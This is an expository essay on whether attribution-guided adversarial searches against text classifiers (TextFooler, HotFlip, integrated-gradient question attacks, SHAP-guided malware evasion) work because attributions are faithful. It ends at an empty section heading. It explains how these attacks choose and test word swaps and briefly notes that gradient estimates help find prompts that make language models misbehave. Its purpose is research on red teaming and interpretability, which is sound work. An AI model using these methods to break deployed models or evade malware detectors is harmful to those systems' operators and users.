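# Does interpretability-guided red teaming find failures because attributions are faithful?

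## How attribution scores steer a search for failures

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) gives a working definition of AI red teaming as structured testing that looks for flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system. In practice, the term covers work ranging from people typing awkward questions into a chatbot to programs that produce thousands of test inputs. Such a program often has to search for failures. It starts from an input that the model handles correctly, changes something, checks the output, and repeats until the model makes a mistake or the budget runs out.

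Most changes to an input don't make the model fail, and a search has many to choose from. A 200-word film review with 50 possible substitutes for each word has 10,000 variants that differ in one word and almost 50 million that differ in two. To decide what to change first, red teamers often turn to interpretability, the study of how models arrive at their outputs. They use attributions, which are scores meant to measure how much each part of an input mattered to the model's output. A guided search uses these scores to choose which changes to make.

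Searches guided by attribution scores find many failures. This success is weaker evidence than it seems that the scores describe the model correctly, because of how the search uses them.

### Adversarial examples

A sentiment classifier sorts reviews into positive and negative. In an example from *ICE* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026), one such classifier labels the phrase "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" positive with a confidence of 0.78. Suppose a red teamer wants to make this classifier, the target model, fail.

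The red teamer is looking for an adversarial example, a slightly altered input that the model gets wrong although a person would not. Jin, Jin and colleagues (2020), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, state two conditions. If $F$ is the model's label for a text, $X$ the original and $X_{adv}$ the altered version, then

$$F(X_{adv}) \neq F(X) \quad \text{and} \quad \mathrm{Sim}(X_{adv}, X) \geq \varepsilon,$$

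where Sim measures how close two texts are in meaning and grammar, and $\varepsilon$ is the least similarity that the test accepts. The second condition does real work. Swap "gorgeous" for "hideous" and the label may well flip, but a human reader might change their verdict too, and nobody has found a fault in anything. Swap it for "beautiful" and a flip is a failure.

The search space is the set of altered inputs that the rules allow. Each run of the target model on a candidate is a query. The attack success rate is the share of attacked inputs for which the search finds a failure.

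### Scoring the words

Write $F(x)$ from here on for the model's confidence in its label. A neural network receives word $i$ as a list of numbers, the vector $x_i$. One cheap attribution is gradient saliency:

$$s_i = \left\lVert \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i} \right\rVert$$

A word's gradient score measures how fast the output changes when the word's vector changes slightly. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) introduced the idea for images in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*. They started from a linear model, where the size of a pixel's weight is its importance. A deep network is not linear, but a linear function approximates it near a given image, and that function's weights are the gradient. Pixels with high scores are those that need to change least to affect the output most. One backward pass through the network computes all the scores.

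Gradient times input multiplies that gradient by the word's own vector:

$$g_i = x_i \cdot \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}$$

*Not Just A Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016) interprets this as a first-order estimate of how the output would change if the input were set to zero, meaning that the estimate extends the model's current slope in a straight line. *Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable* (Wang, Tuyls and colleagues, 2020) gives a common version for text, which uses the gradient of the loss (a number that is high when the model is wrong). This version takes absolute values and scales them so that the scores of a sentence sum to one.

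Straight lines go wrong where the model is flat. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a one-variable example: a function that climbs from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and stays at 1 from then on. At $x = 2$ the slope is zero, so saliency and gradient times input both give the variable a score of zero, even though it is the only thing the output depends on. Their remedy, integrated gradients, adds up the slopes along the straight path from a blank baseline input $x'$ to the actual input:

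$$IG_i = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

In the example, the baseline is 0 and the slope is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second, so the score is $2 \times \tfrac{1}{2} = 1$. This equals the function's total rise, because integrated gradients always sum to the difference between the output at the input and the output at the baseline. The method requires 20 to 300 gradient computations instead of one.

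The deletion score does without gradients altogether:

$$d_i = F(x) - F(x_{\setminus i})$$

Here $x_{\setminus i}$ is the text with word $i$ removed or masked, and the score is the confidence that the model loses. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) describes an early, related method for images, which covers portions of a picture and tracks the classifier's output. For text, *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure* (Li, Monroe and Jurafsky, 2016) measured the relative change in the log-likelihood of the correct label. Some words scored below zero, such as "bonehead" in "the smartest bonehead comedy of the summer", where the model did better without the word. A strongly negative score marks a word that misleads the model, so the method already looks useful for red teaming.

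Two popular methods, LIME and SHAP, remove many words at once. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which deletes random sets of words, records the model's output each time, and fits a linear formula to the results, giving more weight to the versions closest to the original. Each word's coefficient is its score. Ribeiro and colleagues applied LIME to a classifier that told posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy, and found that it relied on words like "Posting" and "Host". *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which starts with every word hidden, reveals them one at a time, and averages each word's effect over every possible order. The five-word phrase above has 120 orders. A 20-word review has more than a million subsets of words, so in practice SHAP relies on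 approximations.

Attention weights are convenient to use as attributions because running the model already produces them. In each layer of a transformer, the design behind current language models, every position takes in information from other positions, and the attention weight is the share it takes from each. Researchers have disputed since 2019 whether these weights explain a prediction.

### Faithfulness, plausibility and deletion tests

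*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes two qualities that earlier work often conflated: plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation looks to people, and faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the model's actual reasoning. For an attribution, faithfulness means how accurately the scores reflect what the output depends on. Highlighting "gorgeous" and "seductive" is plausible because a person would pick those words, but whether it is faithful depends on the classifier and can't be determined by looking at the highlighted words. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore argue that faithfulness tests should not involve human judgement, since people who already understood the model would not need the explanation.

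They also warn against inferring faithfulness from usefulness, and give an invented example. A system highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. People who see the highlights learn to distrust the model when punctuation is highlighted, and they make better decisions. The highlights are useful even though, by design, they carry no information about which words the model relied on.

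How, then, could anyone measure faithfulness? The usual answer is a deletion test: remove the words with the highest scores and see whether the model cares. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark for explanations of text models, define two versions. Let $r$ be the top-scoring words and $m(\cdot)$ the model's probability for its original label. Then

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = m(x) - m(x \setminus r), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = m(x) - m(r).$$

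If the scores are faithful, removing the top-scoring words should greatly lower the probability the model gives its original prediction (high comprehensiveness), and keeping only those words should lower it little (low sufficiency). DeYoung and colleagues average each measure over the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words to avoid relying on one cut-off.

A comprehensiveness value means little without the value for random scores as a baseline. On film reviews, with a classifier built on the language model BERT, comprehensiveness was 0.187 for LIME, 0.142 for gradients and 0.129 for attention, compared with 0.058 for random scores. On a reading-comprehension dataset, attention was barely better than random scores, at 0.036 compared with 0.029.

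Deletion tests can mislead because an input with parts removed may look like nothing in the training data, and the output may drop for that reason alone. Sundararajan and colleagues had pointed this out for images. Deletion tests also rely on what Jacovi and Goldberg call the linearity assumption, that each part contributes independently of the others. In the example phrase, "gorgeous" and "witty" could easily be redundant, so that removing either one changes little but removing both changes a great deal.

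Basu and Chakraborty measure the first problem. In their example, attention picks out "gorgeous" and "seductive". The classifier's confidence is 0.72 with only those two words left and 0.50 with an empty text, so the pair preserves $(0.72 - 0.50)/(0.78 - 0.50)$, or 79%, of the signal. It also beats 46 of 50 random pairs (92%). If the gaps are filled with words from other reviews instead of closed up, confidence falls to 0.61, the preserved share to 39%, and the win rate over random pairs to 68%, even though the attribution and the model are the same.

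Across seven language models and four English tasks, words chosen by attention or gradient attributions did worse than random words in 18 of 56 combinations of model, task and method when the test deleted words. For Llama-3.2, on a task about whether one sentence follows from another, attention beat random words 86% of the time when the test deleted words and 43% when it replaced them. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (2026) reports better results for attributions. Ordering input positions by attribution beat random orders on 91% of targets when the test removed the positions, and on 78% when it put them back. These figures come from different models, scores and procedures, so I would not expect them to agree. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) advises comparing results only where the perturbations are identical.

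*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) defines an attribution as faithful to a model only if its scores predict the effects of a stated family of interventions to within a given tolerance. The definition also requires that the model's training covered the altered inputs, a condition that ordinary deletion fails. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) instead counts how often deletion flips the prediction, which is closer to what an attacker wants than a drop in confidence.

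The tests can also be gamed. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) describes a procedure that raised the comprehensiveness of attention on one dataset from 0.13 to 0.61, and that of random scores from 0.05 to 0.65, without changing the classifier's task performance. Faithfulness is still meaningful as a matter of degree. Jacovi and Goldberg expected no explanation to be perfectly faithful and called for assessing how faithful each one is for a given model, task and input. Plausibility is not a substitute for measuring faithfulness. On the sentence-pair task, Basu and Chakraborty found no detectable correlation between an attribution's win rate and its overlap with the words people had marked.

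### The TextFooler loop

Jin and colleagues built TextFooler, one of the best-known guided searches. It needs only the target model's labels and confidences, not access to its internals.

1. Delete each word in turn, query the target model, and record the deletion score. (If the deletion alone flips the label, the score also includes the gain in confidence for the new label.)
2. Sort the words from highest score to lowest and drop stop words such as "the".
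3. Take the top word and collect up to 50 near-synonyms. Discard those with the wrong part of speech and those that shift the meaning of the sentence too far, according to an automatic similarity measure.
4. Query the target model on each version that remains.
5. If any version flips the label, return the one closest in meaning to the original and stop. Otherwise keep the substitute that lowers the confidence most, and go back to step 3 with the next word.

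If the loop runs out of words to replace before the label flips, the search reports no failure. In the running phrase, with invented figures, "gorgeous" might score highest, and replacing it with "beautiful" might lower the confidence in "positive" from 0.78 to 0.66. No substitute for "gorgeous" flips the label, so the loop keeps "beautiful" and moves on to "seductive". Replacing that with "alluring" lowers the confidence to 0.47, which flips the label, and the loop stops.

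The procedure is greedy, meaning it never revises a choice, and it worked very well on the models of its day. It cut BERT's accuracy on short film reviews from 86.0% to 11.5% while changing about a sixth of the words. The reviews averaged 20 words, and the attack used an average of 166 queries on each. Scoring takes one query per word, so only about an eighth of the queries were for attributions, and most of the rest were for trying substitutes.

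### Predicting a swap with the gradient

A red teamer who can see inside the model has a quicker way to choose. Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, estimate the effect of a specific swap before making it. Represent the choice of word at position $i$ as a row of zeros, one for each word in the vocabulary, with a single 1 at the word actually there. Replacing word $a$ with word $b$ subtracts 1 in one place and adds 1 in another. If $J$ is the loss on the true label, the first-order estimate of the change is

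$$\Delta J \approx \frac{\partial J}{\partial x_i^{(b)}} - \frac{\partial J}{\partial x_i^{(a)}}.$$

Ebrahimi and colleagues worked mainly with single characters, and *OutFlip* (2021) gives the same estimate for words. The estimate ranks every possible swap at every position using one forward and one backward pass, whereas an exact comparison would need a separate query for each swap. Later methods use similar estimates to search for prompts that make large language models misbehave.

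The estimate is closely related to the gradient attributions. In terms of word vectors it equals $(e_b - e_a) \cdot \partial J/\partial x_i$, where $e_a$ and $e_b$ are the vectors of the old and new words. When $e_b$ is zero, this is gradient times input, up to sign. The length of the gradient, which is the saliency, limits the estimated effect of any swap of a given size. *AllenNLP Interpret* (Wallace, Tuyls and colleagues, 2019), a toolkit for explaining text models, computes saliency maps and HotFlip attacks from the same gradients. Its version of HotFlip repeatedly replaces the word with the largest gradient until the prediction changes. In one demonstration, replacing "anyone" with "inadequate" in "I would recommend it to anyone" changed the prediction from positive to negative.

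That swap leaves a sentence no one would write, and how many failures a search finds depends partly on whether it allows such edits. With few limits on character changes, HotFlip made a 2017 news classifier err with at least 0.9 confidence on more than 90% of the items it attacked. For a word-level sentiment classifier, Ebrahimi and colleagues required each replacement word to have a similar meaning and the same part of speech as the original. They found only 41 adversarial examples, 2% of the sentences that the classifier had got right, and blamed the strict rules for the low yield.

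### The check on the target model

TextFooler and HotFlip both use scores to propose changes to a text, then run the target model on the changed text. TextFooler does this for every candidate that passes its filters, and HotFlip's search does it for the changes it pursues. A change counts as a failure only when the target model gives the wrong label, so a wrong score may waste queries but can't produce a false failure.

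The running phrase shows how well the search tolerates a poor ranking. Basu and Chakraborty describe a gradient attribution that highlights "a" and "movie", which are about the least helpful words in the phrase. Given that ranking, TextFooler's loop drops "a" as a stop word, uses up to 50 queries on synonyms for "movie", and then reaches the adjectives anyway. The detour mostly adds time, but it may make the search miss the failure if the red teamer has capped the number of queries or changed words.

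False failures do occur, but they have other causes. The similarity filter may let through a substitute that changes the meaning. Systems that generate text often have no label to compare, so a second model judges whether the attack worked, as *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) describes, and that judge can be wrong. A search that skips the check also loses its protection against errors in the estimate. To produce training data quickly, Ebrahimi and colleagues applied all the top-ranked flips at once after a single backward pass, so any error in the estimate carried over into the result.

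A high attack success rate can therefore come from a brittle model, a generous list of substitutes, a loose similarity threshold or a large budget. In TextFooler, the attributions determine only the order in which the loop visits the words. The search can succeed without faithful scores, so its success alone cannot show that they were faithful. Testing whether faithfulness matters requires comparing searches that use the same target model, search space and number of queries, and differ only in their scores. The first question is whether the search finds more failures, or the same failures sooner, with the attributions than without them. If it does, the second is whether this is because the scores accurately reflect what the model's output depends on, or because of something that an unfaithful score could provide just as well.

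## The case that guided search works because attributions are faithful

Perhaps attribution scores help because they are accurate. A search should need fewer tries if it starts with the parts of the input that the output depends on, while inaccurate scores would send queries to parts that hardly matter. If this is right, a red teamer who finds failures quickly with attributions has learned something true about the target model.

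### The linear case

For linear models, this argument is a proof. A linear model multiplies each feature by a fixed weight and adds up the results:

$$f(x) = \sum_i w_i x_i + \beta$$

In a linear model, the gradient with respect to feature $i$ is $w_i$, so gradient times input is $w_i x_i$. Setting the feature to zero also lowers the output by $w_i x_i$, so the attribution and the deletion score are the same number. In *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) prove that integrated gradients and two other popular methods also give this number for a linear model if the baseline is zero.

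Suppose a model computes $f = 3a + b - 2c + 0.5d - 1$ and assigns one label when the output is positive and the other when it is negative. When all four features are 1, the output is 1.5.

| Feature removed | Gradient times input | Deletion score | Output afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ | 3 | 3 | −1.5 |
| $b$ | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| $d$ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| $c$ | −2 | −2 | 3.5 |

A search that follows the attributions removes $a$ first, which flips the sign of the output. No other single removal flips it, and removing both $b$ and $d$ only brings the output down to zero. A search that removed features in random order would need 2.7 removals on average to flip the sign, counting an output of zero as no flip.

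In a linear model, the features don't interact, so removing the $k$ features with the highest scores lowers the output at least as much as removing any other $k$. A greedy search therefore does as well as one that revises its choices. HotFlip's estimate of the effect of a swap is also exact, because the model's slope is the same everywhere.

Even here, the attribution has to suit the edit. Saliency ignores the gradient's sign and so ranks $c$ second, although removing $c$ pushes the output further from the boundary. Ancona and colleagues illustrate a related problem with a model of two investments, $C = 1.05x_1 + 10x_2$. An extra dollar adds far more to $C$ in the second investment, but if the first investment is 100 times larger, removing it lowers $C$ more than removing the second. A search that nudges features therefore needs the gradient, while one that deletes them needs the gradient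 times the input.

Neural networks are roughly linear near any given input, so the argument should also hold for small edits. It fails where the output has saturated, and replacing a word is often not a small edit.

### Explanations and counterexamples

Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2019), in *On Relating Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, proved a connection that does not require linearity. They define an explanation of a prediction as a minimal set of feature values that guarantees the prediction, whatever the other features are. A counterexample is a minimal set of feature values that guarantees some other prediction. Their theorem states that every explanation and every counterexample include at least one feature in common, with different values. Otherwise, some input could match both, and the model would have to give it two different predictions.

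Their example is a set of rules that predicts whether a customer will wait for a restaurant table, based on ten features. The prediction "will wait" has two explanations:

- The restaurant has some patrons (as opposed to none or a full house), and the estimated wait is not over 60 minutes.
- It is the weekend, the restaurant is not in the top price bracket, and the estimated wait is not over 60 minutes.

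A counterexample has to contradict both explanations. An estimated wait of over 60 minutes does this by itself. The only other way to contradict the first explanation is to change the patrons, and the counterexample must then also contradict the second on the weekend or the price. This gives two more counterexamples, one where the restaurant doesn't have "some" patrons and it is a weekday, and one where it doesn't have "some" patrons and is in the top price bracket. There are no other counterexamples, and the same procedure in reverse recovers the two explanations.

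Ignatiev and colleagues make an adversarial example by taking the counterexample closest to a given input and leaving all the other features unchanged. For example, the rules predict that a customer will wait on a weekday at an expensive French restaurant with some patrons and an estimated wait of under ten minutes. Changing the patrons feature flips the prediction, because the weekday and the price already match the rest of a counterexample. Raising the estimated wait to over an hour also flips it. Changing any combination of the other eight features has no effect unless the patrons feature or the estimated wait also changes.

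So anyone with a complete list of explanations can work out the nearest failure without searching for it. *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples* (2020) also warns that explanations may reveal enough about a model for someone to attack it. It adds that finding a counterfactual explanation (a nearby input that would produce a chosen different output) can be the same optimization problem as finding an adversarial example.

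The 2019 theorem concerns explanations that hold across all inputs. *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) distinguishes it from a later duality for a single input, which is closer to what a red teamer needs. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI*, show that a feature belongs to some minimal adversarial example for an input exactly when it belongs to some explanation of the prediction for that input. This is a strong link between explanation and attack, and it means a red teamer would waste queries by testing features that appear in no explanation.

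The trouble is that these explanations are not attributions. They are sets of features that come with a guarantee, whereas an attribution is a list of scores, and the scores need not respect the sets. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, give a model with two features, each 0 or 1:

$$f(1,1) = 1, \quad f(1,0) = 1, \quad f(0,1) = 1.5, \quad f(0,0) = -0.5$$

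At the input $(1,1)$, the output can't change unless the first feature does. SHAP nevertheless gives that feature a score of zero. With both features hidden, the average output is 0.75. Revealing the first feature raises it to 1, a gain of 0.25. If the second feature is already visible, the average is 1.25, and revealing the first lowers it to 1, a loss of 0.25. The two effects cancel:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(1 - 0.75) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - 1.25) = 0$$

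The second feature gets a score of 0.25, so a search guided by SHAP would start with the feature that can't change the output by itself. These are exact SHAP values, so approximation error doesn't explain this.

A defender of the view could answer that SHAP is simply unfaithful here, and that a better score would guide the search correctly. Such scores exist. Huang, Létoffé and Marques-Silva (2025), in *Rigorous Feature Importance Scores based on Shapley Value and Banzhaf Index*, rate each feature by how many adversarial examples it rules out when it is held fixed. In their worked example, an input has seven minimal adversarial examples. One changes features 1 and 2, four change features 1 and 3, and two change features 2 and 3. Splitting the credit for each one equally between the features it changes gives 2.5, 1.5 and 3, so feature 3 ranks first. (Their Shapley-based score divides these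 figures by three.)

These scores are, by construction, faithful to where the failures are. But computing them requires knowing how many adversarial examples there are and which features each one changes, which is what the red teamer is trying to find out. The computation is fast for decision trees, though for models in general the number of feature sets to list can grow exponentially.

Létoffé and colleagues also compared ordinary SHAP with a corrected version that gives a feature a score of zero exactly when it appears in no explanation. They measured how closely the tops of the two rankings agreed, on a scale from 0 to 1. Average agreement ranged from 0.84 for a decision tree on a dataset with only four features to 0.00 for a network that reads handwritten digits.

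The formal method takes too much computation for ordinary red teaming. The algorithm from Ignatiev and colleagues has to solve NP-hard problems repeatedly, and no efficient general method is known for these. They demonstrated it on small networks that told the digit 5 from the digit 6. Each pixel was either black or white, and all but a small patch of each image was fixed. For an image of a 5 with a 20-pixel patch, they found 20 explanations, each a single pixel, and one counterexample, which set the whole patch to white and made the network classify the image as a 6.

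That result is a problem for attributions because any one of the 20 pixels, when black, was enough to guarantee the label. If two or more were black, no single change could flip the label, so changing pixels one at a time would suggest that none of them mattered. The duality shows that a complete and correct explanation would reveal the failures to a red teamer, but not that the scores red teamers actually use are close to such an explanation.

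### Attacks built from integrated gradients

In *Did the Model Understand the Question?*, Mudrakarta, Taly and colleagues (2018) supply experimental evidence. They used integrated gradients to attack three models of the time that answered questions about images, tables and passages of text. The baseline was an empty question, with the image or table left in place, so the scores measured how much each word of the question contributed to the answer. They write that their attacks on the image and table models "serve as empirical validation of attributions".

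The image model correctly answered "very" when asked how symmetrical the white bricks on a building were. Only a few words, such as "how" and "bricks", had high attribution scores. When Mudrakarta and colleagues replaced "symmetrical", which had a low score, with "spherical", the model still answered "very". Across many questions, the highest scores mostly went to generic words that should matter least.

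They then used such words to write three short phrases that added no meaning to a question, and put each one in front of the test questions. Each phrase cut the model's accuracy from 61.1% to between 31.7% and 35.5%. The model answered only 19% of questions correctly whichever of the three was added. For comparison, they wrote three other empty phrases from words with low scores. Accuracy with these was between 49.8% and 55.7%, and the model answered 46.9% of questions correctly whichever one was added.

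The table model did even worse, dropping from 33.5% accuracy to 3.3% when the attack placed each of four phrases before or after the question. Two comparison phrases lowered its accuracy only to 27.1%. The attack's larger number of phrases can't explain the gap, because two of the four were enough to lower accuracy to 5.6%.

This is good evidence that the scores carried information about the models, because the edits were of the same type and the phrases with high-scoring words did much more damage. Still, people wrote all the phrases by hand, and the two sets differed in other ways. On the image task, the attack phrases averaged five words and the comparison phrases fewer than three. Length doesn't fully explain the gap, since accuracy was 32.5% with the only four-word attack phrase and 49.8% with the only four-word comparison phrase. But a handful of chosen phrases can't rule out other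 explanations, and someone without attributions might well have started with common question words such as "what" and "many".

Mudrakarta and colleagues also tested the opposite prediction, that changing the model's input where scores are low should not change the answer. They replaced the subjects of questions with unrelated nouns that consistently received low scores. The image model gave the same answer to 75.6% of the questions it had originally answered correctly. The attributions had predicted a real fault, the model's failure to use the subject of the question. However, the model kept 44.3% of its original accuracy when the question was empty, so much of this stability came from its reliance on the image, which often keeps the answer the same whichever word changes.

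For the model that read passages, the researchers studied an existing attack by Jia and Liang, which adds a sentence to the passage. The sentence resembles an answer to the question but does not change the correct answer. The researchers examined 1,000 pairs of a question and an attack sentence, using only questions the model had originally answered correctly. The attack fooled the model in 508 of these cases.

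They reasoned that an attack sentence should be less effective if it leaves out a word that the model relies on. So they separated the cases in which a noun or adjective in the question had a high attribution but was missing from the attack sentence. The attack failed in 63% of those cases and 40% of the rest. The overall total implies that the groups had roughly 400 and 600 cases, so the 23-point gap is much too large to be due to chance.

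The difference between the two groups may, however, reflect how closely the attack's sentence matches the wording of the question. The attack writes this sentence by turning the question into a statement, replacing nouns and adjectives with their opposites and names with similar names. A sentence that keeps an important word from the question is likely to resemble the question more closely overall. That resemblance would make it easier to fool a model that looks for the part of a passage that best matches the question, whichever word the sentence kept. The split into two groups doesn't control for this. A fairer comparison would use sentences that share the same number of words with the question, some keeping a high-scoring word and others a low-scoring one.

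Mudrakarta and colleagues also restored a high-scoring noun in some failed attacks, which then worked. These examples have the same weakness, because each restored noun also makes the sentence more like the question. In three of the five examples they print, they also put the working version at the start of the passage, so the noun was not the only change.

### Malware detectors

The pattern also appears outside language. In *Explainability Guided Adversarial Evasion Attacks on Malware Detectors*, Aryal, Gupta and colleagues (2024) report that using SHAP scores to choose where to alter malware files worked better than choosing locations at random. However, their detailed figures compare high-scoring parts with low-scoring and opening parts rather than random locations.

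*Why Is SHAP Not a Reliable Standalone Explanation Framework for Malware Detection?* (Mohseni, Raff and Gaur, 2026) gives a reason to be cautious about assuming that faithfulness explains the success of guided search. Features of a program file tend to vary together. The paper proves that one version of SHAP, which fills in hidden features with values that fit the visible ones, can give credit to a feature the detector never uses because that feature helps to predict one it does use. If $m$ features carry the same information and the detector uses only one, each receives $1/m$ of the credit. With four such features, three quarters of the credit goes to features that can't affect the output.

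Their proof means that a high SHAP score alone doesn't show that the detector uses a feature. It doesn't overturn the attack result, which used a different approximation of SHAP. A search could do well with scores that are accurate for some features and badly wrong for others, as long as enough of the high-scoring features matter.

### People who replace words

*Identifying Human Strategies for Generating Word-Level Adversarial Examples* (Mozes, Kleinberg and Griffin, 2022) analyzes data from an earlier experiment in which 43 crowdworkers tried to make a sentiment classifier mislabel film reviews. They did this by replacing words, without changing the sentiment or making the text unnatural. The workers saw each word highlighted according to its deletion score, which the paper calls its saliency. The data contain 170 of the attempts, some successful and some not.

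Attempts that replaced words with higher average scores were more likely to succeed ($r = 0.26$), which supports the view. This result wasn't guaranteed, because a deletion score measures the effect of removing a word, whereas the workers had to replace it. An important word may have no natural substitute that changes the classifier's output.

But a correlation of 0.26 means that the scores explain only about 7% of the variance in success. Some of the rest presumably comes from the choice of substitutes, which deletion scores don't measure. Average scores correlated even more weakly with the drop in the classifier's confidence ($r = 0.12$), explaining between 1% and 2% of the variance.

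It is also unclear whether the workers followed the highlights. If they had started with the most important words, high-scoring words should have been replaced early, but the correlation between a word's score and its place in the sequence of replacements was only −0.05. The workers needed about 11 queries per review, compared with 140,000 for one automated attack, but the weak correlation makes it hard to credit the highlights for that efficiency. Mozes and colleagues count their results as further support for using these scores in automated attacks, but acknowledge that they can't be certain the workers used them.

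The workers may have already known which words matter in a film review. Of the words they replaced, 22.9% had a positive or negative meaning, a higher share than for any of the four automated attacks in the study. Such words probably tend to have high deletion scores in a sentiment classifier, so a worker who ignored the highlights and chose these words could have produced a similar correlation.

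## The case that guided search needs only a rough ordering

A red teamer can find failures quickly without knowing much about what the model depends on. Because the search checks each change on the target model, trying changes in an order only somewhat better than chance may be enough. If so, success is weak evidence that the attributions are faithful, since there are other ways to get such an order.

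### Cheap guesses and reliable checks

Computer scientists have studied how to search with a prediction that may be wrong. *Algorithms with Predictions* (2020) starts with finding an entry in a sorted list. Binary search compares the target with the middle entry, discards the half that can't contain it, and repeats. With a guess about the target's position, the search can start there instead, move outwards in growing steps until it passes the target, and run binary search on that stretch. If the guess is off by $\eta$ places, this takes at most about $2\log_2 \eta$ comparisons.

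In a list of a million entries, plain binary search takes about 20 comparisons. A search that starts from a guess 16 places off takes at most 8, and one that starts 1,000 places off takes no more than plain binary search. Even a useless guess only about doubles the number of comparisons. *Tree Search With Distributional Predictions* (2026) notes that, for lists of any length, searching from a guess is never worse than plain binary search by more than a constant factor.

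A wrong guess is harder to recover from in red teaming than in searching a sorted list, where each comparison shows which side the target is on. A failed word substitution gives little hint about which word to try next, but a rough order can still save many queries.

### The price of an accurate ranking

Suppose a sentence has 20 words, and the model fails if the red teamer replaces any one of four vulnerable words with the right substitute. Trying a word takes $T$ queries, one for each substitute.

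In a random order, the four vulnerable words divide the other 16 into five groups: those before the first vulnerable word, those after the last, and three groups in between. Each group has $16/5 = 3.2$ words on average, so the search reaches a vulnerable word on try number

$$\frac{20+1}{4+1} = 4.2$$

on average. Now take a score that costs nothing to compute and puts three of the four vulnerable words in its top ten, in random order within the ten. This is a crude score, since chance alone would put two of them there. The search now needs $(10+1)/(3+1) = 2.75$ words on average.

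A perfect ranking by deletion scores puts a vulnerable word first, so the search has to try only one word. But computing the scores takes 20 queries, one for each word in the sentence.

| Order | Words tried | Total queries | At $T = 5$ | At $T = 50$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 4.2 | $4.2T$ | 21 | 210 |
| Rough, free score | 2.75 | $2.75T$ | 13.75 | 137.5 |
| Perfect deletion ranking | 1 | $20 + T$ | 25 | 70 |

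When each word has few substitutes, the perfect ranking needs the most queries of the three. It needs as many as random order at $T = 6.25$, where $4.2T = 20 + T$, and as many as the rough score at about $T = 11.4$. Real searches fall on both sides of these values. TextFooler considers up to 50 substitutes per word. *Don't Search for a Search Method* (Berger, Riezler and colleagues, 2021) examined stricter rules, under which a word with any permitted substitutes had fewer than three on average.

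The example favors rough orders by assuming that one change is enough. TextFooler replaced three or four words in a typical short film review. If a failure requires changing two vulnerable words, all three orders need twice as many words, and the perfect ranking overtakes random order at about $T = 3.1$.

The example also sets no limit on the number of changed words. If the rules allow only three, a random order reaches a vulnerable word 51% of the time, the rough score 71%, and the perfect ranking every time. Such limits may help explain why experiments disagree about how much the ranking matters. When Jin and colleagues chose TextFooler's words at random and kept the share of changed words the same, the attack on BERT became ineffective. *LimeAttack* (2023) describes an attack that ranks words with LIME and was allowed up to 1,000 queries per text. Choosing words at random lowered its success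 rate against BERT by 9% on one film-review dataset and 6% on another, although the random version also changed more words and used more queries.

A rough ordering still has to be better than random. If a score ranked all four vulnerable words last, the search would have to try 17 words to find one, about four times as many as a random order would need on average.

### Directions that are only roughly right

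A similar argument applies to searches that follow gradients. Let $g$ be the gradient of the loss $J$ on the correct label, which the attacker wants to raise. For a small step of size $\eta$ in a direction $v$ of length 1,

$$J(x + \eta v) \approx J(x) + \eta\, v \cdot g = J(x) + \eta \lVert g \rVert \cos\theta,$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between $v$ and $g$. To first order, any direction with a positive cosine raises the loss, and stepping the opposite way lowers it. An attacker who writes the goal as a loss to minimize, such as the model's confidence in the correct label, therefore needs only a positive cosine too. A direction with a cosine of 0.2 makes a fifth of the progress per step that the exact gradient would.

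*Prior Convictions* (Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry, 2018) tested how accurate the gradient has to be in an attack on an image classifier. The attack used only the sign of each gradient entry and moved every pixel value up or down by the same small amount. When a random 20% of the signs were set correctly and the rest were chosen by coin flip, one step made the classifier mislabel more than 60% of 1,000 images, though random noise of the same size might also have fooled it on some of them. The right and wrong coin flips cancel out on average, so the expected first-order effect was only a fifth of what fully correct signs would have produced.

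Better gradient estimates may also not be worth the extra queries. *Query-efficient Meta Attack to Deep Neural Networks* (2019) compares two attacks that estimate gradients from queries. When any wrong label counted as success, one attack's estimates had an average cosine similarity of 0.36 with the true gradient, and it needed 3,268 queries. The other attack's estimates were slightly better, at 0.40, but it needed 25,344 queries.

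Rough directions can even be enough to train a network. Training normally sends errors backwards through the same weights that produced the output. *Random synaptic feedback weights support error backpropagation for deep learning* describes an algorithm that uses random weights for the backward pass instead. The resulting signal only needs to have a positive inner product with the correct one on average.

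These results involve many small steps or small changes to many pixels. Replacing a word is a larger change, so a positive cosine doesn't guarantee that a given swap will raise the loss.

### Other sources of a useful order

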